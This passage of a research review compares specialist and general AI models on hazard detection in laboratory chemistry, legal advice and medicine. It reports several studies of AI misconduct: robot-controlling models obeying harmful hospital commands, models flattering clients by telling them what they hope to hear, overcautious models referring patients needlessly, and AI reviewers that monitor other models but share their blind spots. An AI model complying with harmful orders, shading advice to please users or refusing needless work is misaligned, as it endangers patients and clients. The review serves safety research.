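without any knowledge of chemistry.

Han, Tang and colleagues think the models were trained on too little text about these chemicals, since much of the information is in restricted databases. The models also split long chemical names into fragments of about four to six characters, which may hide what the names mean.

Looking up each substance in a GHS database would avoid both problems. A simple program could do this without specialist training or a language model, and it could answer nearly every handling question correctly because the answer key comes from the same classification. When Han, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to Google Search and Wikipedia, its accuracy and precision improved on a small sample of the property questions. However, the model also failed more often to finish within the allowed number of steps, which would leave the hazard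 unchecked if the experiment went ahead anyway.

Lookups are less useful when the danger comes from how chemicals are stored or used. A search on each bottle would return the right hazard class for the oxidizer and the solvent, but the agent would still have to notice that they share a shelf and check whether those classes are compatible. A tool could check all 190 pairs on a shelf of 20 bottles, but only if someone had entered the shelf's contents. In the pipeline accident, ethanol's hazard class would have indicated the fire risk but not the danger of static electricity. Hazard classes also don't reflect the added danger when a chemist makes a batch a thousand times larger.

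Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on LabSafety Bench, where many of the dangers are procedural, using ChemCrow, an agent that gives a general model 18 chemistry tools. With the tools, accuracy fell slightly on the text-only multiple-choice questions and rose slightly on the scenarios, especially for predicting consequences. The researchers think the longer descriptions in the scenarios made relevant information easier to retrieve.

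They also tried a simpler form of retrieval that added two passages from official safety documents to each question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate. The researchers suspect that correct but general advice distracted the models from the details that mattered, although they did not test this. Adding two short passages is a very basic form of retrieval, so a better-designed tool, like the clinical products that led on NOHARM, might still help.

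Background information helped weaker models. Vicuna-13B's accuracy rose by about 23 points when the researchers gave it short notes on a question's topic, which GPT-4o had written without seeing the question. The notes did little for the strongest models and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Looking up background information is therefore most useful for a model that lacks the facts, and the strongest general models already have many of them.

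### Models of 2026

The more recent *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Intern-S1-Pro, a very large model trained for science. Its 756 open-ended questions cover organic synthesis and materials science and are based on real laboratory materials such as photographs and instrument readings. The table shows selected scores on the 21 questions about experimental safety and on the whole benchmark.

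| Model | Safety questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.9% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 23.8% | 28.8% |

The order of the models in that column is uncertain because it is based on only 21 safety questions. Intern-S1-Pro's last place on the whole benchmark is more reliable, since it scored eight points below the next-worst model. Bias against Intern-S1-Pro is unlikely to explain this result, because several of the study's researchers work at the Shanghai laboratory that developed it. But the model differs from the others in much more than its scientific training, and the study did not include its base model.

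The scores look low partly because the marking was strict. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD participants averaged 45.9%, five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. The best general models were therefore close to the PhD average on laboratory judgment as a whole, but safety was not scored separately in that comparison. The percentages can't be compared with those from LabSafety Bench, which used different questions and scoring.

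Specialists examined the errors of the three strongest models. In 40.0% of the errors, the model misread or overlooked evidence, for example in a photograph. In another 35.8%, its explanation or advice did not fit the state of the experiment. Only 7.3% came from applying a common laboratory rule where the case required a different approach.

Training on more chemistry text would probably do little to reduce the first kind of error. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, notes that laboratory hazards such as transparent glassware are often hard to see. MedGemma's clearest gains in medicine came from training on medical images, so a chemistry model trained on many photographs of real experiments might improve similarly. Li, Liu and colleagues did not compare such a model with its base model.

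### A fair test on laboratory scenarios

Researchers could test whether chemistry training improves hazard recognition by training one copy of a current open-weight model on chemistry and another on the same amount of general text. The second copy would serve as a control, since any further training can change how a model answers. Chemists would then write each scenario in two versions, with and without a hazard, much as Ghafouri planted errors in copies of correct clinical records. For example, the oxidizer would be beside the solvent in one version and in its own cabinet in the other.

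The models should first receive an ordinary request, such as turning the storage plan into a checklist, and only later a direct question about hazards. Narrow requests can suppress warnings, as they did in Shin's radiology experiment. When asked directly, every model should name the same number of hazards, so that none gains an advantage by listing more.

About 230 scenarios would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two copies. This assumes that the chemistry copy alone would catch the hazard in 20% of the scenarios and the general copy alone in 10%, with the two agreeing on the rest. LabSafety Bench already has 404 scenarios, which chemists could adapt by adding a safe version of each.

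Researchers should test both copies with and without a hazard database. If the chemistry copy's lead disappeared when both had the database, its training would have added mainly facts that a database can supply more cheaply. If the lead remained on dangers such as those from scale or static electricity, that would be good evidence that chemistry training helps a model recognize hazards in a procedure.

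## Do legal models spot legal risks better than general models?

Legal training has fairly consistently raised general models' scores on legal tests, though some of the gains are tiny and much of the evidence comes from the models' own developers. Nearly all of these tests measure whether a model can tell if a specified risk is present. Legal products have not been clearly more accurate than ChatGPT. Almost no evidence exists on how often any of these systems warns of a risk that nobody asked about.

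### Hazards in what a document leaves out

Suppose a small company asks a chatbot to tidy the wording of a supply contract. In the contract, the company promises to cover the other side's losses (an indemnity), with no upper limit. One large claim could cost the company more than the contract is worth, even though every sentence may be clear and legally valid.

Leaving out advice can be just as harmful. Someone who asks whether a dismissal was unfair also needs to know the deadline for bringing a claim, because a correct account of the law won't help them once it has passed. A manager who forwards a lawyer's memo to an outside consultant may waive privilege, the protection that keeps such advice from the other side in a lawsuit. A model asked to draft the covering email could prevent this only by warning the manager about a risk they hadn't mentioned.

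Unlike these errors of omission, advice for the wrong jurisdiction is an error of commission, but it can be just as hard to notice. For example, a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor may be enforceable in one US state and void in California, and an answer that is right for the first state will look just as convincing to a reader in California.

### Issue spotting

Law students learn to first identify the legal questions a set of facts raises, a skill called issue spotting. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of tests built by lawyers and computer scientists, includes 17 issue-spotting tasks. In 16 of them, a model reads a post from Reddit's legal advice forum and decides whether it concerns a particular area of law, such as immigration or welfare benefits. GPT-4 averaged 82.9% and GPT-3.5 averaged 60.9%, while many small models scored near the 50% expected from guessing.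 GPT-4 scored above 95% on immigration, traffic and estates but only 70.6% on torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence.

Spotting legal issues is harder in practice than on the benchmark, because nobody tells the model which area of law to look for. A model can also label a post about a dismissal "employment" without noticing that the deadline for a claim is close. The benchmark's first results covered only general-purpose models, because the researchers could find no public English-language legal model in July 2023.

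In March 2024, the company Equall released the legal model SaulLM-7B. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of the general model Mistral-7B on 30 billion tokens of legal text, then fine-tuned it on general and legal instructions. The resulting model scored 0.61 on a version of LegalBench with simpler prompts, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.55. When fine-tuned on general instructions only, the legal model still scored 0.59, so most of its lead did not depend on the legal instructions.

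SaulLM-7B did better than Mistral at issue spotting but worse at working out the outcome of a case under a stated rule. Such a model might recognize that a deadline matters but miscalculate whether it has passed. Practice on similar questions may also explain part of its lead in issue spotting. Colombo and colleagues kept benchmark test sets out of the training data, but they illustrate how they made the legal instructions with a Reddit post about a dismissal, labeled "employment", which closely resembles the LegalBench tasks.

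Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) made a better-controlled comparison with Equall's two larger models in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*. They gave the smaller of two general Mixtral models the same instruction and preference training with and without a stage of legal pretraining. Legal pretraining raised its scores by about 7%, with similar gains in all five kinds of task, including issue spotting. Most medical models showed no such consistent benefit over their base models. The gain is somewhat surprising because the researchers think Mixtral had probably already seen most of this public legal text. However, the pretraining stage also included mathematics and general instructions, so the legal text may not account for the whole gain.

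The developers report that their models outscored GPT-4 as of May 2024 but were slightly weaker than Mixtral and Llama 3 at following general instructions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how their models would compare with the frontier models of 2026.

### Dangerous clauses and missing ones

Contract tests come closer to the hazards that clients face. *Evaluating Customized vs. Generalist Transformer-based Models for Legal Contract Classification* (Singh, Karaca and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 legal models with nine general ones on three tasks. The models had to find sentences in online terms of service that might be unfair under European consumer law, identify the topic of a contract provision, and decide whether a lease clause creates an obligation, a right or a prohibition.

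SaulLM-7B barely improved on Mistral-7B in these tests. Its macro-F1 score was higher by 0.3 points on unfair terms, 0.2 on topics and 1.5 on leases. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Much smaller legal models did better. Contracts-BERT scored 83.4 on unfair terms, compared with 81.3 for the general BERT model of the same size and 81.6 for the best general model, which is about three times as large.

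Contracts-BERT correctly classified some clauses that the best general model misclassified, including ones that limit a company's liability or let it end the agreement on its own, which are real hazards for a customer. But Singh and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference, and rare categories contain few sentences, so a two-point lead could come from a handful of clauses. A general model had the best score on contract topics, although Singh and colleagues write in their summary that legal models consistently outperformed general ones. The study included no frontier model.

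The content of the legal training seems to have mattered more than its amount. Contracts-BERT, trained on about 76,000 contracts, scored higher on average than newer legal models trained on much larger collections that mixed contracts with court cases and legislation. Every model in the study was also trained on examples from the task itself. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), that kind of training still gave an older model, Span NLI BERT, an advantage in deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. None of the recent open-weight general models matched its overall accuracy. Several did equal or beat it at finding contradictions, which may matter more for safety because a client who is wrong about what a contract says can easily breach it.

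*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) found that general-purpose models matched junior lawyers at identifying legal issues in contracts. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 general models and model variants on 102 commercial contracts. For each of 41 types of clause, the model had to copy out the relevant text or reply "no related clause", which was the correct answer in 70% of cases.

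The study reports F1 and a related score, F2, which gives more weight to sensitivity. Together they determine the sensitivity:

sensitivity = 3 ÷ (5/F2 − 2/F1)

Precision can then be calculated from F1. The table shows both for four of the models, along with the share of existing clauses that each model reported as absent.

| Model | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision | Existing clauses reported as absent |
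|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 69% | 60% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 | 41% | 74% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 62% | 45% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 71% | 38% | 1.1% |

Sensitivity here is the share of clauses that a model quoted in full, so a partial quotation counts as a miss. Qwen3 8B has a higher F1 than Gemini even though it marked a quarter of the existing clauses as absent. Gemini almost never did this, but judging by its precision, it quoted some clause in about half of the cases where the contract had none.

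Overlooking a clause is the worse mistake when the clause is harmful, such as an automatic renewal, but quoting an irrelevant sentence is worse when the clause is protective, such as a cap on liability, because the reader may think the protection exists. A single sensitivity figure for all 41 clause types doesn't reflect this difference.

Liu and colleagues left out SaulLM-7B because it can process only 32,000 tokens at a time, and the longest contract has more than 300,000 characters. As a result, their study doesn't show whether legal training helps with long contracts. This limit is a practical weakness of older specialist models, since a model that processes only part of a contract can't identify what the contract is missing. The study also gave each model a question about the clause to find, so it didn't test whether models can work out which risks to look for.

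Models that draft contracts can create hazards as well as miss them. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) proposes scoring drafts on 22 types of clause for 34 kinds of failure. One rule stops high marks elsewhere from hiding a critical defect, so a polished agreement with one disastrous clause would score badly, much as a plan that omits an urgent test does on NOHARM.

### Legal products and ChatGPT

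Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published two reports on legal products in 2025. The February report covered seven tasks, including summarizing documents and editing contracts. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists the products as CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver, none of which is a general chatbot. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, lawyers did better than the tools at editing contracts and at complex work that required more reasoning. Contract editing is probably the task where spotting a risk matters most.

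For its October report, *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI put 200 questions on US law, supplied by law firms, to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions without using generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing its source.

The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, which was more accurate on five of the ten types of question and tied on one. They scored six points higher on citation quality, which made up 40% of the total score, so this added about 2.4 points to their overall lead. Their databases evidently helped them find good sources but did not make their answers more accurate.

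Fourteen questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Most participants did much worse on these, but ChatGPT's average did not fall. This is too few questions to establish that ChatGPT handles such problems better, but it gives some reason to doubt that a legal database protects against jurisdictional errors.

Another question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The answer was three, but Colorado's requirement was due to end on July 1, 2025, the month Vals collected the responses. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado. ChatGPT, which can search the open web, correctly named the two states where the requirement remained, though it cited only an article. A curated library can therefore omit a recent change in the law, which is a hazard for anyone who relies on the old rule.

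Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI from the tasks in the February report, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing in October. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors tend to withdraw after poor results, the published average overstates how well legal products perform. But the missing products may also include some of the best, so the report doesn't show how legal products in general compare with ChatGPT.

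More recent tests favor specialized products but are weaker evidence. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026), which reads like a press release, reports that the contract-review product Ivo nearly matched an experienced attorney and clearly beat Claude for Word. LegalOn, another vendor, compared its product with general models at checking contracts against a set of guidelines. The general models had to check the whole contract against every guideline in a single pass. A lawyer could get better results from them by asking about one provision at a time. Another language model picked the winners, partly for their reasoning and evidence, although the general models had been asked only whether the contract met each guideline.

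### A randomized trial with law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial led by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared how the retrieval tool Vincent AI and OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model o1-preview affect their users' work. In the trial, 127 law students each completed six assignments: two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The assignments included an email to a client, a contract and an analysis of a complaint.

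LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of students' work on four of the six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them. Both kinds of system are known to invent citations and facts, and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from Vincent's maker, says that Vincent made fewer of these errors than o1-preview. That is a safety advantage, because an invented case can get a lawyer into serious trouble. But inventing a case is a different error from missing a risk, and the reported results don't show whether students with either system overlooked fewer risks to the client.

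### Harvey's change of models

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has used both specialist and general models. It first worked with OpenAI on a custom model trained on US case law, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. In 2024, Harvey said its proprietary models outperformed the leading general models on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark, producing 74% of a finished, expert-quality piece of work.

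Harvey (2025) announced in May that it was adding general models from Anthropic and Google to its product. Seven models now outperformed the original Harvey system on BigLaw Bench, which the company attributed to general models getting better at basic legal reasoning. This doesn't prove that specialist training failed, because Harvey didn't say it had dropped its custom model. The company had also adapted the seven models to its own software, so the comparison wasn't between a legal product and ordinary chatbots. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) later reported scores of about 90% for general models, up from 60% in 2024.

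By June 2026, Harvey was training specialist models again. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that GLM-5.1, an open-weight general model, met 85.3% of the grading criteria on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark before legal training and 91.3% after it. The trained model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The comparison with the base model is good evidence that the training helped with these tasks, although Harvey designed the benchmark and sells the resulting technology.

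A stricter score for the same benchmark is more relevant to omissions. As Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) explains, the all-pass rate counts only tasks on which a model meets every criterion. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 91.3% of the time, it would complete the whole task with probability

0.913²⁰ ≈ 0.16

or about one time in six. The trained model's actual all-pass rate was 12.6%, up from 5.9%, and Blockchain News gives 13.2% for Opus 4.8. The specialist therefore met more criteria overall, but the frontier model delivered complete work slightly more often. Even this score doesn't isolate danger, because a minor omission fails a task just as a missed deadline does.

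Another specialized model, Harvey Tenet, builds on the general model Kimi K3. Harvey reports that Tenet's all-pass rate was nine percentage points higher than Kimi's on tasks kept out of training, but only two points higher on contracts. Harvey also improved the software around the model, so training may not account for the whole gain.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

The closest thing to a test of unprompted warnings in this research was a question in the October Vals report that told participants to use the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed the mistake and answered under the correct law. Vals discarded the question because the error was unintentional, and the report doesn't name the product that missed it. Most of the other questions told participants where to search, so they had no chance to choose the wrong jurisdiction themselves.

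A model may also play down a risk because the client hopes it doesn't exist. Harvey tested this with a question about a side letter, an agreement that gives one investor special terms. The letter contained a "most favored nations" clause, which entitles an investor to benefits offered to others. Harvey asked the models how likely certain actions were to trigger the clause, first neutrally, then as a fund manager looking for a loophole, then as an investor hoping to gain. The correct answer was the same each time. Harvey says the test helped it identify models that told people what they wanted to hear, but it doesn't name them or report how often this happened.

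## What is known about models that act, or that check each other?

When a model gives advice, the person who carries it out may notice a danger that the model missed. An agent that places a drug order itself removes that check. Nobody asks it whether a step is dangerous, so it has to raise the question unprompted. An agent can also identify the right action and fail to take it. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu and colleagues examined steps that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out, and found that most often the agent had written the correct action in its notes but never placed the order.

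Steps that are each reasonable can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose an agent orders potassium for a patient, the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the agent places the order again. A patient who receives both orders gets twice the intended dose. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, simulated such lost confirmations. When the software repeated unconfirmed requests without checking the record, the general model Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicate entries in 60 tests. Software that checked the record before repeating a request prevented all of them.

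Small risks add up over a long task. The tasks in *PhysicianBench* required 27 tool calls on average. If each call independently had a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful call would be

1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.24

or about one task in four.

### Harmful commands to a hospital robot

In April 2026, Nakao and Takemoto had 72 language models each control a robot in a simulated patient room. The room held three patients, a nurse, a visitor and equipment including a life-support machine. The robot had 11 skills, such as picking up an object or switching a machine on or off. Each model received 270 harmful commands, 30 in each of nine categories such as theft, physical abuse and delaying an emergency response. GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's reply and planned actions violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models violated these principles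 on 54.4% of the commands, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

The researchers estimated the separate effects of size, release date and model family for 45 open-weight models, using the equation

violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105 × size − 0.130 × release date + family effect

A model one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale) had a predicted violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, and a model released one standard deviation later than average had a predicted rate 13.0 points lower. Once the equation accounted for size and release date, the estimated differences between families fell to zero. That estimate is based on only four families and excludes proprietary models, whose developers don't publish their sizes. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones.

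Medical training had no consistent effect on violation rates. The study compared each of 14 medical models with a general-purpose counterpart, and the medical model had the lower rate in seven cases. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was safer than Gemma at 27 billion parameters but less safe at 4 billion.

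UltraMedical's result is surprising because Li and colleagues had found the model far more likely than its general counterpart to answer dangerous written questions. The general Llama models may already have been less safe in the robot test, leaving less safety for medical training to remove. Every model in the Llama family had a violation rate above 60% in that test. Nakao and Takemoto note that models that refuse harmful requests in conversation often refuse less when they must answer in a fixed format, as a robot's controller does. A medical model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor guide to its behavior as an agent.

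Adding a reminder to behave responsibly only lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also raised MedGemma 4B's refusal rate for harmless robot commands from 7.0% to 96.3%.

The study measures whether models refuse harmful commands, not whether they notice accidental danger. In a typical command, a user tells the robot to ignore a sounding emergency alarm, so the danger is in the command itself. Some commands are closer to honest mistakes, such as an order to immediately increase the oxygen from a life-support machine. Most model families complied more often with commands about medical devices and emergencies, which can resemble legitimate orders, than with commands to steal or destroy things. Like the MEDHARM scores, the violation rate doesn't show whether a model missed the danger or recognized it and complied anyway. To test for accidental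 danger, researchers could give the robot a normally harmless command in a situation that makes it harmful, such as bringing water to a patient who must not drink before surgery.

### Missed referrals in simulated primary care

Few tests of agents score harmful actions and include both specialized and general models. *PhysicianBench* and the tests of lost confirmations used only general models. Harvey compared legal agents with general ones but counted unmet grading criteria instead of harmful actions. No published laboratory test appears to compare chemistry models with general ones as agents.

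One test that includes both kinds of model is *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen models played a family doctor, with simulated patients based on real visits that senior physicians had checked. Each model could ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer the patient to a specialist. Treating a patient who needed a referral counted as a safety failure. Of the 485 cases, 201 required a referral.

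Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 77.1% and referred 13.4% of the patients whom a family doctor could have treated. Kimi K2.6, another general model, missed only 40.3% of the necessary referrals but referred 71.8% of the patients who didn't need a specialist. Kimi apparently referred patients who needed a specialist no more often than patients who didn't, so its lower miss rate reflects a lower threshold for referral rather than better recognition.

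Chen and colleagues place the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B in the same overcautious group as Kimi, so it may have missed fewer referrals than the Claude models without being better at telling which patients were in danger. One medical model isn't enough to tell whether medical training causes this caution, and Kimi's results show that a general model can be overcautious too.

The study also found that diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points as the number of actions available to the agents grew from two to six. In the versions with fewer actions, the researchers supplied the information that the missing actions would have produced, so the agents did worse because they had to decide what to find out and when to stop. The largest average drop, 7.0 points, came when they had to choose which tests to order.

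### What a second reviewer can add

If no person checks an agent's actions, another model could. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same hazards. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of hazards, and a warning from either one is enough to stop the action. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1%. If they miss exactly the same hazards, the share is still 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between,

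share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers together would miss 5.5% of hazards, more than five times the figure for independent errors.

Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 9.75%. Requiring both to flag an action would reduce false alarms but let through any hazard that either reviewer missed.

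Different language models tend to make the same errors. The six models that Ghafouri used to check records of an agent's work missed between 4% and 29% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, a majority vote would have missed about 5%, but it missed 13%. In all 18 of the more serious errors that the majority missed, the agent had misreported a value from the patient's record. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a model wrongly judged a record safe, its explanation mentioned the contradiction. Adding a reviewer with better medical knowledge might not have helped in those nine cases, because the model had already noticed the contradiction but didn't treat it as a problem.

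Legal questions show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but many of those correct answers were outvoted. A hospital could keep correct warnings from being outvoted by investigating every warning, even one from a single model, if it had enough staff to handle the false alarms.

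### One model reviewing another on NOHARM

Wu and colleagues tested review by AI models in both versions of NOHARM, their benchmark of harmful and omitted medical advice. In December 2025, one model wrote a plan, and one or two others then revised it in turn to reduce harm. In the best chain, Llama 4 Scout, a small open-weight model from Meta, wrote the plan, then the frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro revised it, followed by the retrieval tool LiSA.

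The three systems had different strengths. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest restraint of any single model, meaning an unusually large share of its suggestions were of doubtful value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest safety score and LiSA the highest completeness. The chain may have worked well because a first model that makes many suggestions leaves out fewer important steps, and the later models can remove the bad ones. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

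The five best chains of three models scored 8.0 percentage points higher on safety than the five best single models, and 4.9 points higher than the five best pairs. The comparison with single models somewhat favors the teams, because the researchers tested 31 single models but more than 140 teams, and the best five of a larger group tend to score higher.

The researchers also gave each three-model team a diversity score, from 1 for the same model in every role to 3 for models from three different companies. Each additional point was associated with a safety score about 5 percentage points higher. But a mixed team is also more likely to include at least one strong model, which could explain part of the gain. This analysis used only general models from Meta, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, so the December evidence for adding a specialized system comes mainly from the one winning chain.

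In the July 2026 results, the gains depended on a strong final reviewer. Reviewing a different model's work beat self-review by 2.6 points, so some of the benefit came from the two models making different errors. The teams included only frontier general-purpose models, so the results don't show whether a specialized reviewer would produce larger gains.

The final reviewer matters because it can remove a correct warning as well as add a missing one. The share of hazards missing from the final plan is

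final miss rate = m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × d

where m is the first model's miss rate, c is the share of missed hazards that the reviewer catches, and d is the share of correct warnings that it removes. Suppose the first model misses 10% of hazards. A strong reviewer that catches half of these and removes 1% of the correct warnings lowers the miss rate to 5.9%. A weak reviewer that catches a fifth and removes 5% raises it to 12.5%, so the patient would be safer without the review.

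A reviewer that sees too much of the first model's work may also be more likely to make the same errors. In the December chains, each reviewer received everything the earlier models had read and written. Ghafouri found that judges were worse at catching misreported values when they saw the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and the data from the patient's record. Their score for this type of error fell by 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A reviewer might therefore catch more if it listed the dangers in a case before reading the first model's plan, although neither study tried this.

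### Do specialist and general models make different mistakes?

Pairing a fine-tuned specialist with its own base model may be a poor choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. MedGemma and Gemma, for example, share both. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so pairing two of the strongest models may help less than their individual scores suggest.

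MedGemma and Gemma made different errors in Ghafouri's experiment, but the differences give little reason to add the medical model. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma and the other four judges caught all nine. Across all the planted errors, MedGemma caught 78% and Gemma 85%, and each wrongly flagged 3% of the correct records. MedGemma might still have caught some other errors that Gemma missed, but Ghafouri doesn't report the overlap. The best single judge scored 0.81, and combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85.

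A simple program complemented the language models much better. Ghafouri's rule-based checker detected 71% of the planted errors and a majority of the models detected 87%. If their misses were independent, the two together would detect

1 − 0.29 × 0.13 ≈ 0.96

and they actually detected 97%. The checker caught every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong codes for tests, drugs or referrals, while the majority of the models caught all of the wrong codes. The program and the models evidently failed for different reasons. For known hazards that someone can write as a rule, such as a missing potassium test before a potassium order, a program may therefore be a better second reviewer than another language model.

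A retrieval tool could fall between these extremes. Its library may contain a warning that a general model doesn't know or wouldn't think to mention, but the model reading the library may be the same general model the tool is paired with. In July's NOHARM results, LiSA's advice had potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the safest general model's advice did in 8.9%. Both systems would fail in about 0.3% of cases if their failures were independent, and in 2.9% if the general model also failed wherever LiSA did. With 100 underlying cases, that is the difference between roughly zero and three shared failures, so even a published list of each system's failures wouldn't show how independent they are without many more cases.
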